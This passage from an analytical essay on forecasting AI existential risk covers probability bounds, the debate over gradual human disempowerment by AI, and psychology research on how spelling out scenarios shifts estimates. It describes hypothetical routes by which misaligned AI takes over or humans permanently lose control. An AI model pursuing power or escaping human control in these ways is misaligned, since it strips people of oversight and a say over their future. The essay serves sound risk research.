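Suppose someone gives takeover 5% and misuse 2%, as the second forecaster did, and uses the "alignment fan's" numbers for survival. Her lower bound on the total risk is 7% and her upper bound is 21.6%. The 14.6 points between them belong to futures on neither list, which may turn out well or badly. If the accidental war was on neither list and she now gives it 2%, the lower bound rises to 9% and the upper bound stays at 21.6%. A new survival story would lower the upper bound without changing the lower one. Either discovery narrows the range, and she doesn't have to decide how the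 remaining points divide between good and bad outcomes. If she has a single best estimate inside the range, she still has to decide whether it already allowed for the new scenario.

However, missing stories are only one source of error, and the bounds are reliable only if the listed probabilities are accurate. If alignment has a 20% chance of success, not the 50% that the "alignment fan" gives it, her calculation should come to 34.6%, and the total could be well above her supposed upper bound of 21.6%. Similarly, overestimating the listed routes to catastrophe can push the lower bound above the true risk.

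Underestimates are less harmful. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI systems would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. If that is right and the pessimist's 10% for alignment is far too low, her 65.6% is still a valid upper bound, though not a very useful one. Cautiously low probabilities for the items on both lists therefore give more dependable bounds but a wider range.

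Both lists also have to use the same definition of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AI systems govern the world but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The two forecasters count any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe. Under their definition, some of the futures that the method puts under alignment would count as catastrophes, which would raise the upper bound. The deadlines matter less in this case, because an upper bound on the risk over thousands of years is also an upper bound on the risk before 2100.

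Dung suggests comparing the two bounds, since at least one of the estimates is wrong if the lower bound is above the upper bound. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to her listed routes to catastrophe and 78.4% to her listed ways of surviving, which leaves only 21.6% for catastrophe. Her probabilities total 108.4%, when they cannot exceed 100%.

She can't tell from the test which number to change. She may have overestimated the chance of takeover or of alignment, or counted the same future on both lists because she defined catastrophe differently each time. Scaling all her estimates down in proportion would give a total of 27.7%, but that is right only if she overestimated each one by the same factor. Wrong estimates can also pass the test. For example, bounds of 7% and 21.6% do not cross, even if the true figure is 34.6%.

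Dung also hopes that examining a growing number of concrete scenarios will make estimates more precise. That will happen if people judge each scenario accurately. But if they tend to overestimate the probability of the scenarios they list, every addition to either list will bring the bounds closer together, even if the estimate has not improved.

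## Gradual disempowerment as a test case

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do what people used to do, even if developers align AI systems with their users' intentions and keep them away from criminals. Someone who lists takeover and misuse as the main dangers may overlook this possibility. Researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a new route to catastrophe or a new description of old ones, so it is a good test of the distinctions in earlier sections.

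### Losing control without a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper and used to lead a team at Anthropic, applied this to democracy in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies, so states treated people well because they needed them.

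AI could remove that need. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how the handover might happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and its competitors have to follow. Later, a company's board overrules its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the systems had the better strategy. Government officials find they no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change them.

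A state that is funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. Duvenaud expects activism to become people's main source of influence. If 30% or 40% of the population has no job and plenty of time to block roads, he thinks governments will restrict civil liberties to avoid collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area make the others harder to defend. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

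Life might be pleasant for a long time, and Duvenaud imagines people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when land or energy runs short, and the resources that support one family could instead support a great deal of machine activity. By then people would have no way to insist on their share. Because people need substantial resources to flourish, Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction.

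### Whether it is a separate danger

Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, called gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about two known dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people. He accepted that most people could lose their influence this way, but doubted that everyone would lose it if alignment were solved. He argued that even if wages disappeared, somebody would own the machines and receive the income, and that governments could tax any money AI systems earned for themselves. People would also still choose which culture to pay for, and anyone harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, which would discourage others from following them.

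Davidson also pointed out that only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably agree to prevent it. He guessed that universal disempowerment with alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He took one version more seriously, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. He was unsure this state could last, because people would set millions of very capable systems to work on alignment. If those systems were faithful enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next.

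Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, claimed that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem if developers could align each AI system with its user. People would ask their AI systems how a proposed change would affect their own power, and selfishness would be enough to make shareholders, directors and officials reject changes that left them with none, even without coordination. Greenblatt also worried that some people would use AI to take power from everyone else, but he thought that problem needed different remedies.

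Defenders of the paper replied that leaders have less freedom than this assumes, because a chief executive or prime minister often does what the institution requires and sincerely believes in it. One defender proposed a simple model with two competing groups of people and AI systems. The first group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same order but insists that its people stay in charge. Only the more powerful group survives, so the first group wins, but its people have lost control of it. Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive. If the second group can keep its property and defend itself, it grows somewhat less because of its caution but still survives.

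The same defender noted that an aligned AI system could still offer its user a dangerous bargain, such as a successor that would defeat a rival but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user who feared losing might accept. If users accepted ten such offers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%, assuming the risks were independent.

One of the paper's authors thought the dispute depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The author was unsure of the answer, but compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans faithfully represent the monkeys but cannot earn as much as humans who work for themselves. Companies keep bidding for the land, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell.

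Duvenaud pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. This is a fair reply to the claim that owners will stay powerful. But the aristocrats survived, and Duvenaud admitted he had no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small income from the machine economy forever.

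Critics in *Gradual disempowerment*, an online discussion of the paper, also wanted a more concrete story. One asked for a scenario with plausible steps that ends with AI systems, rather than shareholders or dictators, in control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the paper includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. He expected people to organise and fight back. Duvenaud expects resistance too, but thinks competition will prevent any government from slowing automation, whatever its voters want.

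The argument is stronger for most people losing influence than for everyone losing it, because human owners and rulers would have a motive to stop the process and the means to try. The paper's defenders have given reasons why the owners and rulers might fail, but haven't described in detail how that would happen.

### The first forecaster's entries

The paper's effect on the first forecaster's total risk depends on where she had counted these futures before she read it. She had assigned 5% to takeover, 2% to misuse, 3% to unlisted routes and 90% to no catastrophe.

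If Davidson's description is right, she may have little risk to add. Her takeover category already included disempowerment by misaligned systems, and she may have counted permanent rule by a small group under misuse. She can list gradual disempowerment separately by moving one percentage point to it from each of those categories, which leaves her total at 10%.

Her total also stays at 10% if the scenario's probability comes from her catch-all category. Someone who followed the subject could easily have allowed for the scenario there, since Sotala had described a similar dependence on AI decisions years earlier.

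The total rises if she had assumed that solving alignment would make people safe. Suppose 60 of her 90 points for "no catastrophe" covered futures in which developers build very powerful AI and align it with its users. The other 30 covered futures in which AI never becomes that powerful or people stay safe in some other way. If the paper convinces her that 5% of the aligned futures end in permanent disempowerment, she has to move three points (5% of 60) to catastrophe, which raises her total from 10% to 13%.

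| How she classifies the scenario | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Unlisted routes | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the paper | 5% | 2% | – | 3% | 90% | 10% |
| It re-describes takeover and misuse | 4% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 90% | 10% |
| It was one of the unlisted routes | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| It makes takeover more likely | 6% | 2% | – | 3% | 89% | 11% |
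| It happens in 5% of aligned futures | 5% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 87% | 13% |

The 11% row is based on a comment by one of the paper's authors, who was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it increases the risk of takeover. Suppose the forecaster thinks a takeover is 8% likely if people hand over most important decisions to AI and 4% likely if they don't. She had given the handover a 25% chance, so her estimate for takeover was 5%. If the paper persuades her that the handover is 50% likely, her estimate rises to 6%. She doesn't need a separate entry for the handover, because it matters here only as a cause of takeover, which is already on her list.

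In the last row, the new scenario's probability comes out of the 60 percentage points that she had considered safe, so it could raise her total much more than a scenario that shares a common cause with takeover. Her total would be 22% if 20% of aligned futures ended in disempowerment and 10.6% if 1% did, so she needs a reason for choosing 5%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three steps she would have to consider: people transfer important decisions to AI, they lose meaningful influence as a result, and they lose every realistic way of getting it back. Suppose that in an aligned future she gives the first step a probability of 50%, the second 40% if the first has happened, and the third 25% if both have. The probability of all three is then 5%. The 25% has the least evidence behind it. Growing dependence on AI is evidence about the first step, but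 it does not show that the loss of influence would be permanent.

Davidson's guess gives a lower figure. If the forecaster divides her 5% for takeover by his factor of ten, she gets 0.5% for universal disempowerment in aligned futures, which is less than 1% of the 60 points. Her total would then be 10.5%, unless she had already allowed for this scenario. So a forecaster who shares most of Davidson's doubts may still have to raise her total slightly.

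Jedlička's objection is another reason to lower the 5%, though not all of the probability she removes should go back to "no catastrophe". He expects resistance to create more possible futures, some with serious social conflict. He also argues that people respond to what they expect of AI as well as to what it does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Publishing this scenario could therefore lower the risk by prompting safeguards, or raise it by making rivals hurry.

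The second forecaster, who has no catch-all, can make the same calculation. If he decides that three of the 93 points he gave to "no catastrophe" belong to futures where AI is aligned but people are still disempowered, his total rises from 7% to 10%. The ratio rule would give 9.79% because it takes part of the three points from takeover and misuse, but he has no reason from this scenario to think either is less likely.

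In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch estimated about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and goes extinct, and an "additional 50%" chance of extinction after people gradually cede control to AGI. Together, these risks come to about 85% if both figures are shares of all possible futures, but about 67.5% if the 50% applies only to futures in which humanity survives the first danger.

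A reader of Critch's post asked whether the two entries were separate. In most of the reader's own models, any AI advanced enough to cause extinction through loss of control within a decade would make the slower process redundant. Critch's use of the word "additional" suggests he had already removed the overlap.

Duvenaud's figure is harder to convert into separate entries. Wiblin asked him to divide his probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave a single total of 70% to 80% by 2100. Earlier in the conversation, he had said the most likely future goes some way towards gradual disempowerment before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. The first forecaster would therefore list many of the futures in his total under takeover, so she should not treat that total as his estimate for the new scenario alone.

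### A wider definition of catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment can also raise a total by changing what a forecaster counts. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a loss of meaningful influence that people cannot reverse. Any of these may follow a worldwide disaster, but the third could also happen without one. If E is any of the three outcomes and D is the disaster, then

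P(E) = P(E and D) + P(E and not D).

The first term is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the probability that one of the three outcomes occurs if the disaster does. Dropping the second term assumes that it is zero.

Suppose a third forecaster has always estimated AI risk by thinking about disasters. She puts the chance of a worldwide disaster caused by AI at 20%, and the chance of one of the permanent outcomes if one happens at 40%, so her total is 8%. After reading about gradual disempowerment, she adds 4% for permanent loss of influence without any disaster and reports 12%.

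If she always thought such a loss was 4% likely, only her definition has changed. If she would have said 1% before reading the paper, her old total under the new definition was 9%, and the paper has raised it by three points. The published figures are 8% and 12% in both cases.

The two forecasters in the running example have less excuse for this confusion because they counted permanent loss of human control from the start. But they didn't make clear who has to keep control. If five people used obedient AI to rule the world forever, humans would still control the future, but almost no one would have a say in it. One participant in a discussion of the paper argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a single billionaire took over and killed nearly everyone else. Another found this disgusting. These participants could agree on how likely that future is and still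 report different total risks.

Another participant gave about 40% to "something in the ballpark" of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy. Loss of democracy is a grave harm, but it need not be permanent. The category is so broad that it is unclear how much of the 40% would meet the two forecasters' definition.

Whether a future in which people are safe and comfortable counts as a catastrophe can depend on the definition. If humans keep the solar system while AI takes the rest of the universe, some people would call the outcome good, but it is an existential catastrophe by Nick Bostrom's definition because it permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. One commenter suggested that optimists who put the probability of "doom" at 10% to 20% may implicitly put the probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense at 90% to 98%.

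Duvenaud's answers shift even more. He defines doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, and he almost counts a future in which most people die and fascinating new beings replace humanity. Wiblin asked what his figure would be if a dynamic future full of such beings counted as good. Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, mainly from the chance that some stable power imposes the wrong values forever. The gap of at least 60 points comes from a judgement about which futures are good, since what he expects to happen is the same in both answers.

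### Why the division still matters

A forecaster whose total risk estimate stays at 10% may still have reason to change her plans. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, warns that a measure against one scenario can make another worse. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies could reduce the risk of losing control of the models and keep them from terrorists, but it could also leave a small group with powers that nobody else can check. Wider access spreads power but makes misuse easier.

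Suppose such a restriction would cut the risk of takeover from 5% to 4.5% and halve the risk of misuse, but double the risk of gradual disempowerment because most people would lose their influence sooner. The table shows how the first forecaster would judge the restriction before and after she moves two percentage points from her catch-all to the new scenario. Before the move, she has no reason to think the restriction would affect her unlisted routes.

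| Her list and the policy | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Unlisted routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old list, no restriction | 5% | 2% | – | 3% | 10% |
| Old list, restriction | 4.5% | 1% | – | 3% | 8.5% |
| New list, no restriction | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| New list, restriction | 4.5% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 10.5% |

The restriction lowers the total by 1.5 points on the old list but raises it by half a point on the new one. She should therefore oppose a policy she used to support, even though reading the paper left her total at 10%. This result depends on the invented effects, and a restriction that raised the risk of gradual disempowerment by only half would still be worth having.

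Barak prefers narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, so he considers giving defenders access at least as important as blocking attackers. For biological weapons, he sees refusals by AI models as a stopgap until better defences are in place, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

How the risk is divided also affects how much alignment research can reduce it. In the row of the earlier table with a 13% total, suppose researchers made every takeover future an aligned one. That would remove the five percentage points for takeover, but 5% of those newly aligned futures would end in disempowerment, so the total would fall to 8.25%. If half of all aligned futures ended in disempowerment, the total would start at 40% and fall only to 37.5%. Someone who believed the higher estimate would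 want much more work on institutions. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue progressively and requiring human oversight. Greenblatt thought most of these proposals would do little against the dangers he considered more likely, such as misaligned AI and human power grabs.

Davidson and Duvenaud also differ on timing. Davidson thought people could leave much of this work until the problem became visible, when they would understand it better and have powerful AI to help. Duvenaud wants better institutions in place before people lose their bargaining power. Yet he said that ordinary research on loss of control remains massively underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment is much harder to make progress on. A forecaster could therefore accept Duvenaud's high estimate of total risk and still direct additional funding to conventional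 safety research.

Barak's own list ends with a catch-all he calls "hot mess", in which several smaller failures combine into a disaster with no single cause. He thinks a bad outcome is most likely to take this form. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack then leads the US government to withhold new models from general use. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side strikes first, so a restriction that might have prevented misuse helps lead to war.

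Someone who assigns most of her total risk estimate to such combinations cannot plan for each one. Barak therefore favours measures that would help in most cases, including better technical safety, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments, and a wide distribution of AI's economic benefits.

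## How estimates move when a scenario is spelled out

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how spelling out a scenario does affect people's probability estimates, rather than how it should affect them. They usually describe the same event to different groups in more or less detail. They call it "unpacking" when a list of an event's specific forms replaces a general description. Unpacking adds no evidence about the event, so someone who had already considered every form should give the same probability either way.

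### Causes missing from a list

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had seven branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, fuel and ignition systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the branches.

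Among people without special knowledge of cars, those who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of the failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined. Those who saw the diagram without these three branches should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%. About five-sixths of the missing share went to the other branches still shown. Mechanics did better, but they raised "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have.

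This is the best-known evidence that people assign too little probability to a catch-all category. But every car in the study had already failed to start, so people were only dividing a fixed total. A forecaster who overlooks a route to catastrophe may similarly assign too much probability to takeover, in which case her total could still be right. Her total is too low only if she gave the missing probability to "no catastrophe", and the car study could not test for that. Specialists also don't always neglect the catch-all. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, the median for "other scenarios" was higher than for any of the five named ones.

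People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. But adding detail to the whole diagram, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Listing a new scenario separately may therefore raise its perceived importance more than describing it at length.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect "all other problems" in a fault tree. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failure to think of causes broadly threatens such estimates, and that ambiguous categories add to the problem.

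### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of these effects. They held that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different answers. Each description has some degree of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability she gives to A rather than B is

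support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

The theory assumes that unpacking a description into specific forms usually increases its support, because people are reminded of forms they had overlooked or find them more vivid. Suppose someone gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 10 and "AI causes no catastrophe" a support of 90, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She then considers the routes separately and gives takeover a support of 6, misuse 4, accidental war 4 and everything else 2. The support for catastrophe is now 16, which raises her estimate to 16 ÷ 106, or 15%.

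Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If she had instead thought through several ways of surviving, and the support for "no catastrophe" had risen from 90 to 120, her estimate would have fallen to 7.7%. If she had unpacked both sides, it would have been 11.8%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. Tversky and Koehler also found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, while their probabilities for the separate parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. The excess was smaller when people estimated how often something happens than when they estimated the probability of a single case.

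The direction depends on the examples, though. In a 2004 paper on typical and atypical unpacking, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing typical examples left estimates about the same, while listing weak, atypical ones lowered them. People gave a lower probability for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than for death from "disease". They apparently judged the whole category by the poor examples listed. If this carries over to AI, illustrating the danger with an outlandish scenario might worry readers less than giving no example.

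### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

A scenario usually adds a cause to an outcome, and this can lead people to break the rule of probability that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and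 suspension together. The second event is a special case of the first, yet its average estimate was more than three times as high.

Students also rated a flood as more likely when its cause was specified. On average, they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Adding a motive can also raise estimates. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and had students rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police.

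People make fewer such errors when they think about numbers of cases instead of percentages. In one version of a health question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share making this error fell to 25% when students estimated how many men out of 100 fit each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

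Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them to estimate probabilities, because details can make a coherent story seem more plausible even though they can only make it less probable. They also warned that people who judge by stories think an outcome is more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps than if it can happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. If AI catastrophe can happen in many unlikely ways, as supporters of the many-paths argument believe, people could easily overestimate the probability of each scenario they read and still underestimate the total.

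### Longer lists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through many detailed scenarios, including some for the futures of Canada and Japan. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more susceptible to this error than those with one big theory, although they had made better forecasts. They could see how each scenario might come true, and gave too many of them too much credence.

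Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation for why listing an item raises the probability people give it. They suggested that people start with equal shares for all the items on a list and don't adjust enough for what they know. In five studies published in 2005, they found that people's answers leaned towards equal shares. The lean was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Unlike the person in Pettigrew's example about Jan's politics, who had nothing else to go on, Fox and Clemen's participants leaned this way even when they knew something about the subject.

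Suppose the second forecaster believes the total is 7%, but his answers fall one-tenth of the way from his beliefs to equal shares. The table shows what he would report with different lists.

| Items on the list | Catastrophe's equal share | Total he reports |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 11.3% |
| Takeover; misuse; no catastrophe | 67% | 13.0% |
| Takeover; misuse; accidental war; no catastrophe | 75% | 13.8% |
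| Catastrophe; four other outcomes | 20% | 8.3% |

Adding accidental war to the second list raises his reported total by 0.8 points, although he thinks catastrophe is no more likely than before. The last row would apply to a questionnaire that divided "no catastrophe" into four outcomes.

### The survey of AI authors

The best evidence on how wording affects estimates of AI risk comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They had asked two of the three questions in 2022. The paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the averages.

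| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | 2022 median and mean | 2023 respondents | 2023 median and mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%; 15.7% | 1,321 | 5%; 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10%; 20.5% | 661 | 10%; 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 655 | 5%; 14.4% | 41% |

AI advances could lead to extinction through inability to control advanced AI, but also in other ways, such as misuse. Anyone with consistent views would therefore give the general cause at least as high a probability as the narrower one. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Random assignment still makes the groups alike on average, so if the same views lay behind both sets of answers, the first row should be at least as high as the second, but it was lower in both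 years.

The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. Respondents favour round numbers, so when about half of a group answers 10% or more, a few people can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the first group 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% in the second. The means differ by 3.2 points. By a rough calculation from the published spread of answers, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points came from groups of only 149 and 162 people, and chance could have produced it about one time in twelve. The effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the disagreement among the researchers.

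Support theory and the conjunction fallacy both predict this result, because only the second question supplies a mechanism. The first leaves respondents to think of one, and some may not have had one in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

Other explanations involve no error of judgement. Some respondents may have taken the second question to mean "if humans are unable to control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which can correctly have a higher answer than the first. The phrase "future advanced AI systems" may also have led people to assume that such systems will exist. Some may have read "AI advances causing human extinction" narrowly, counting an AI system that escapes control but not a government that uses AI to start a war. That would bring the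 answers to the two questions closer together, though it wouldn't by itself make the answer to the narrower question higher.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the first of these explanations in their heart-attack problem. Students who had committed the fallacy estimated, on average, that 45% of men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what percentage of men over 55 had had one, estimated 59%, so the first students were not simply answering that question. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people think of the chance of the effect given the cause, and that this higher figure pulls their answer up. The same could have happened with the AI researchers, but the published rounds don't include a similar check.

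By contrast, adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it should if some of the risk lies further off. Respondents can evidently take account of a restriction. A deadline only rules out possibilities, whereas "inability to control" also suggests a new way for the outcome to happen.

Nearly all the respondents were also asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, against 16.2% for the general question, even though the category can include disasters other than extinction and the assumption should raise the risk, unless respondents expected most of the danger to come from weaker systems. The median was again 5%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Support theory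 predicts a lower figure when the alternatives are listed separately. A tendency to divide the total equally would also lower the figure, because an equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with two. People who would otherwise have answered 50% or more may also have given lower figures because their answers had to add up to 100%.

Another part of the survey listed eleven scenarios, including false information, engineered viruses and AI systems with the wrong goals, and asked how much concern each deserved. Of the 1,345 people who saw this list, 115 added an "other" scenario, and three-quarters of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. So few people may have added one because a long list discourages people from thinking of what is missing, because they were busy, or because the eleven scenarios already covered their worries.

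Wording can matter far more to people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, and those who first saw example odds for other improbable events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those asked in a different way. Grace and colleagues thought AI researchers' expertise might protect them from such a large effect. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, which also suggests that more examples would not have drastically lowered their answers. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 reports that those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little had the same median, 5%, as the whole group.

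AI Impacts, which runs the survey, wrote in the same post that it had run another round in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. Its blog still listed none in January 2026, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, used the 2023 figures. Opinion may have changed since 2023. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ, and neither was about the probability of catastrophe, so the answers cannot show whether the effect of naming a cause has changed.

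### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the same people the same survey before and after an evening event, whereas other surveys compare different people who read different words. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

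Respondents answered a risk question with the same wording as the general one in the survey of AI authors, but they were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%. Most chose the same range for both questions, while 29 chose a higher range under the assumption and 6 chose a lower one.

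| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. People who already knew the arguments had less to learn, so it makes sense that they changed their estimates less. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend.

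Familiarity made no significant difference to the estimates beforehand, but afterwards the less familiar people tended to give higher estimates than the more familiar ones. If newcomers had simply been overlooking dangers that better-informed people already counted, we would expect them to start lower and catch up. The pattern suggests that some of the rise came from the force of a fresh presentation and would fade, though the newcomers may have judged the arguments correctly while the others had become set in their views. Carlsmith's point about predictable updating applies here too, since a newcomer who knew from this table which way such an evening usually moves people would have reason to adjust beforehand or to distrust the change.

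The sample severely limits conclusions about other audiences. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers. The matched group includes about half of the roughly 180 attendees. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Moving from one middle range to the next counts as 20 points, however small the change of mind. No comparison group heard a different talk, and there was no later survey to find out whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

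The talk also gave reasons to expect a catastrophe, and a listener who finds a reason convincing should change her estimate. The study therefore measures the combined effect of arguments, examples and atmosphere, not the effect of unpacking alone.

### Tests of awareness growth

In most of these experiments, participants could have thought of the extra possibilities themselves. A few researchers have tested what people do when a possibility is new to them, which is closer to the two forecasters' situation.

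*Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology* (Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn, 2024) used short stories with one effect and two possible causes. In one, a gardener finds the lawn wet and wonders whether it rained overnight. Some participants knew from the start that a neighbour's sprinkler might have come on. Others heard about the sprinkler only after judging the chance of rain given the wet lawn. Later, everyone learned that the sprinkler had been running.

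The researchers compared the answers with a method called maximum entropy, under which a person adopts the most even credences that fit what she knows. When she becomes aware of something new, she works out what she would have believed had she known of it from the beginning. In their example, a gardener puts the chance of rain at 15% before looking at the lawn and at about 78% after finding it wet. Learning that the sprinkler exists should leave her estimate at 78%, because she had already allowed a 5% chance that the lawn would be wet if it hadn't rained, and that covered sprinklers whether or not she had thought of them. Learning that the sprinkler ran should lower her estimate to 19%.

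People's answers broadly followed this pattern. In the first experiment, with 237 participants, those who heard about the second cause late gave final answers that did not differ significantly from those of participants who knew about it from the start. The second experiment, with 288 participants, reportedly had the same result. But the paper prints identical statistics for this comparison in both experiments, including a figure that matches the number of participants in the first, so the second set may be a mistake. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that order has no effect.

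The one departure from the method was that participants tended to lower their estimate of rain after just hearing about the sprinkler, before they knew whether it had been running. The drop was significant in the second experiment but not in the first. Participants may have shifted credence from the old cause to the new one, as in the fault-tree study. But the drop could also be reasonable, because they had never been told how often the lawn is wet without rain, and a sprinkler next door is a reason to think this happens more often than they had assumed.

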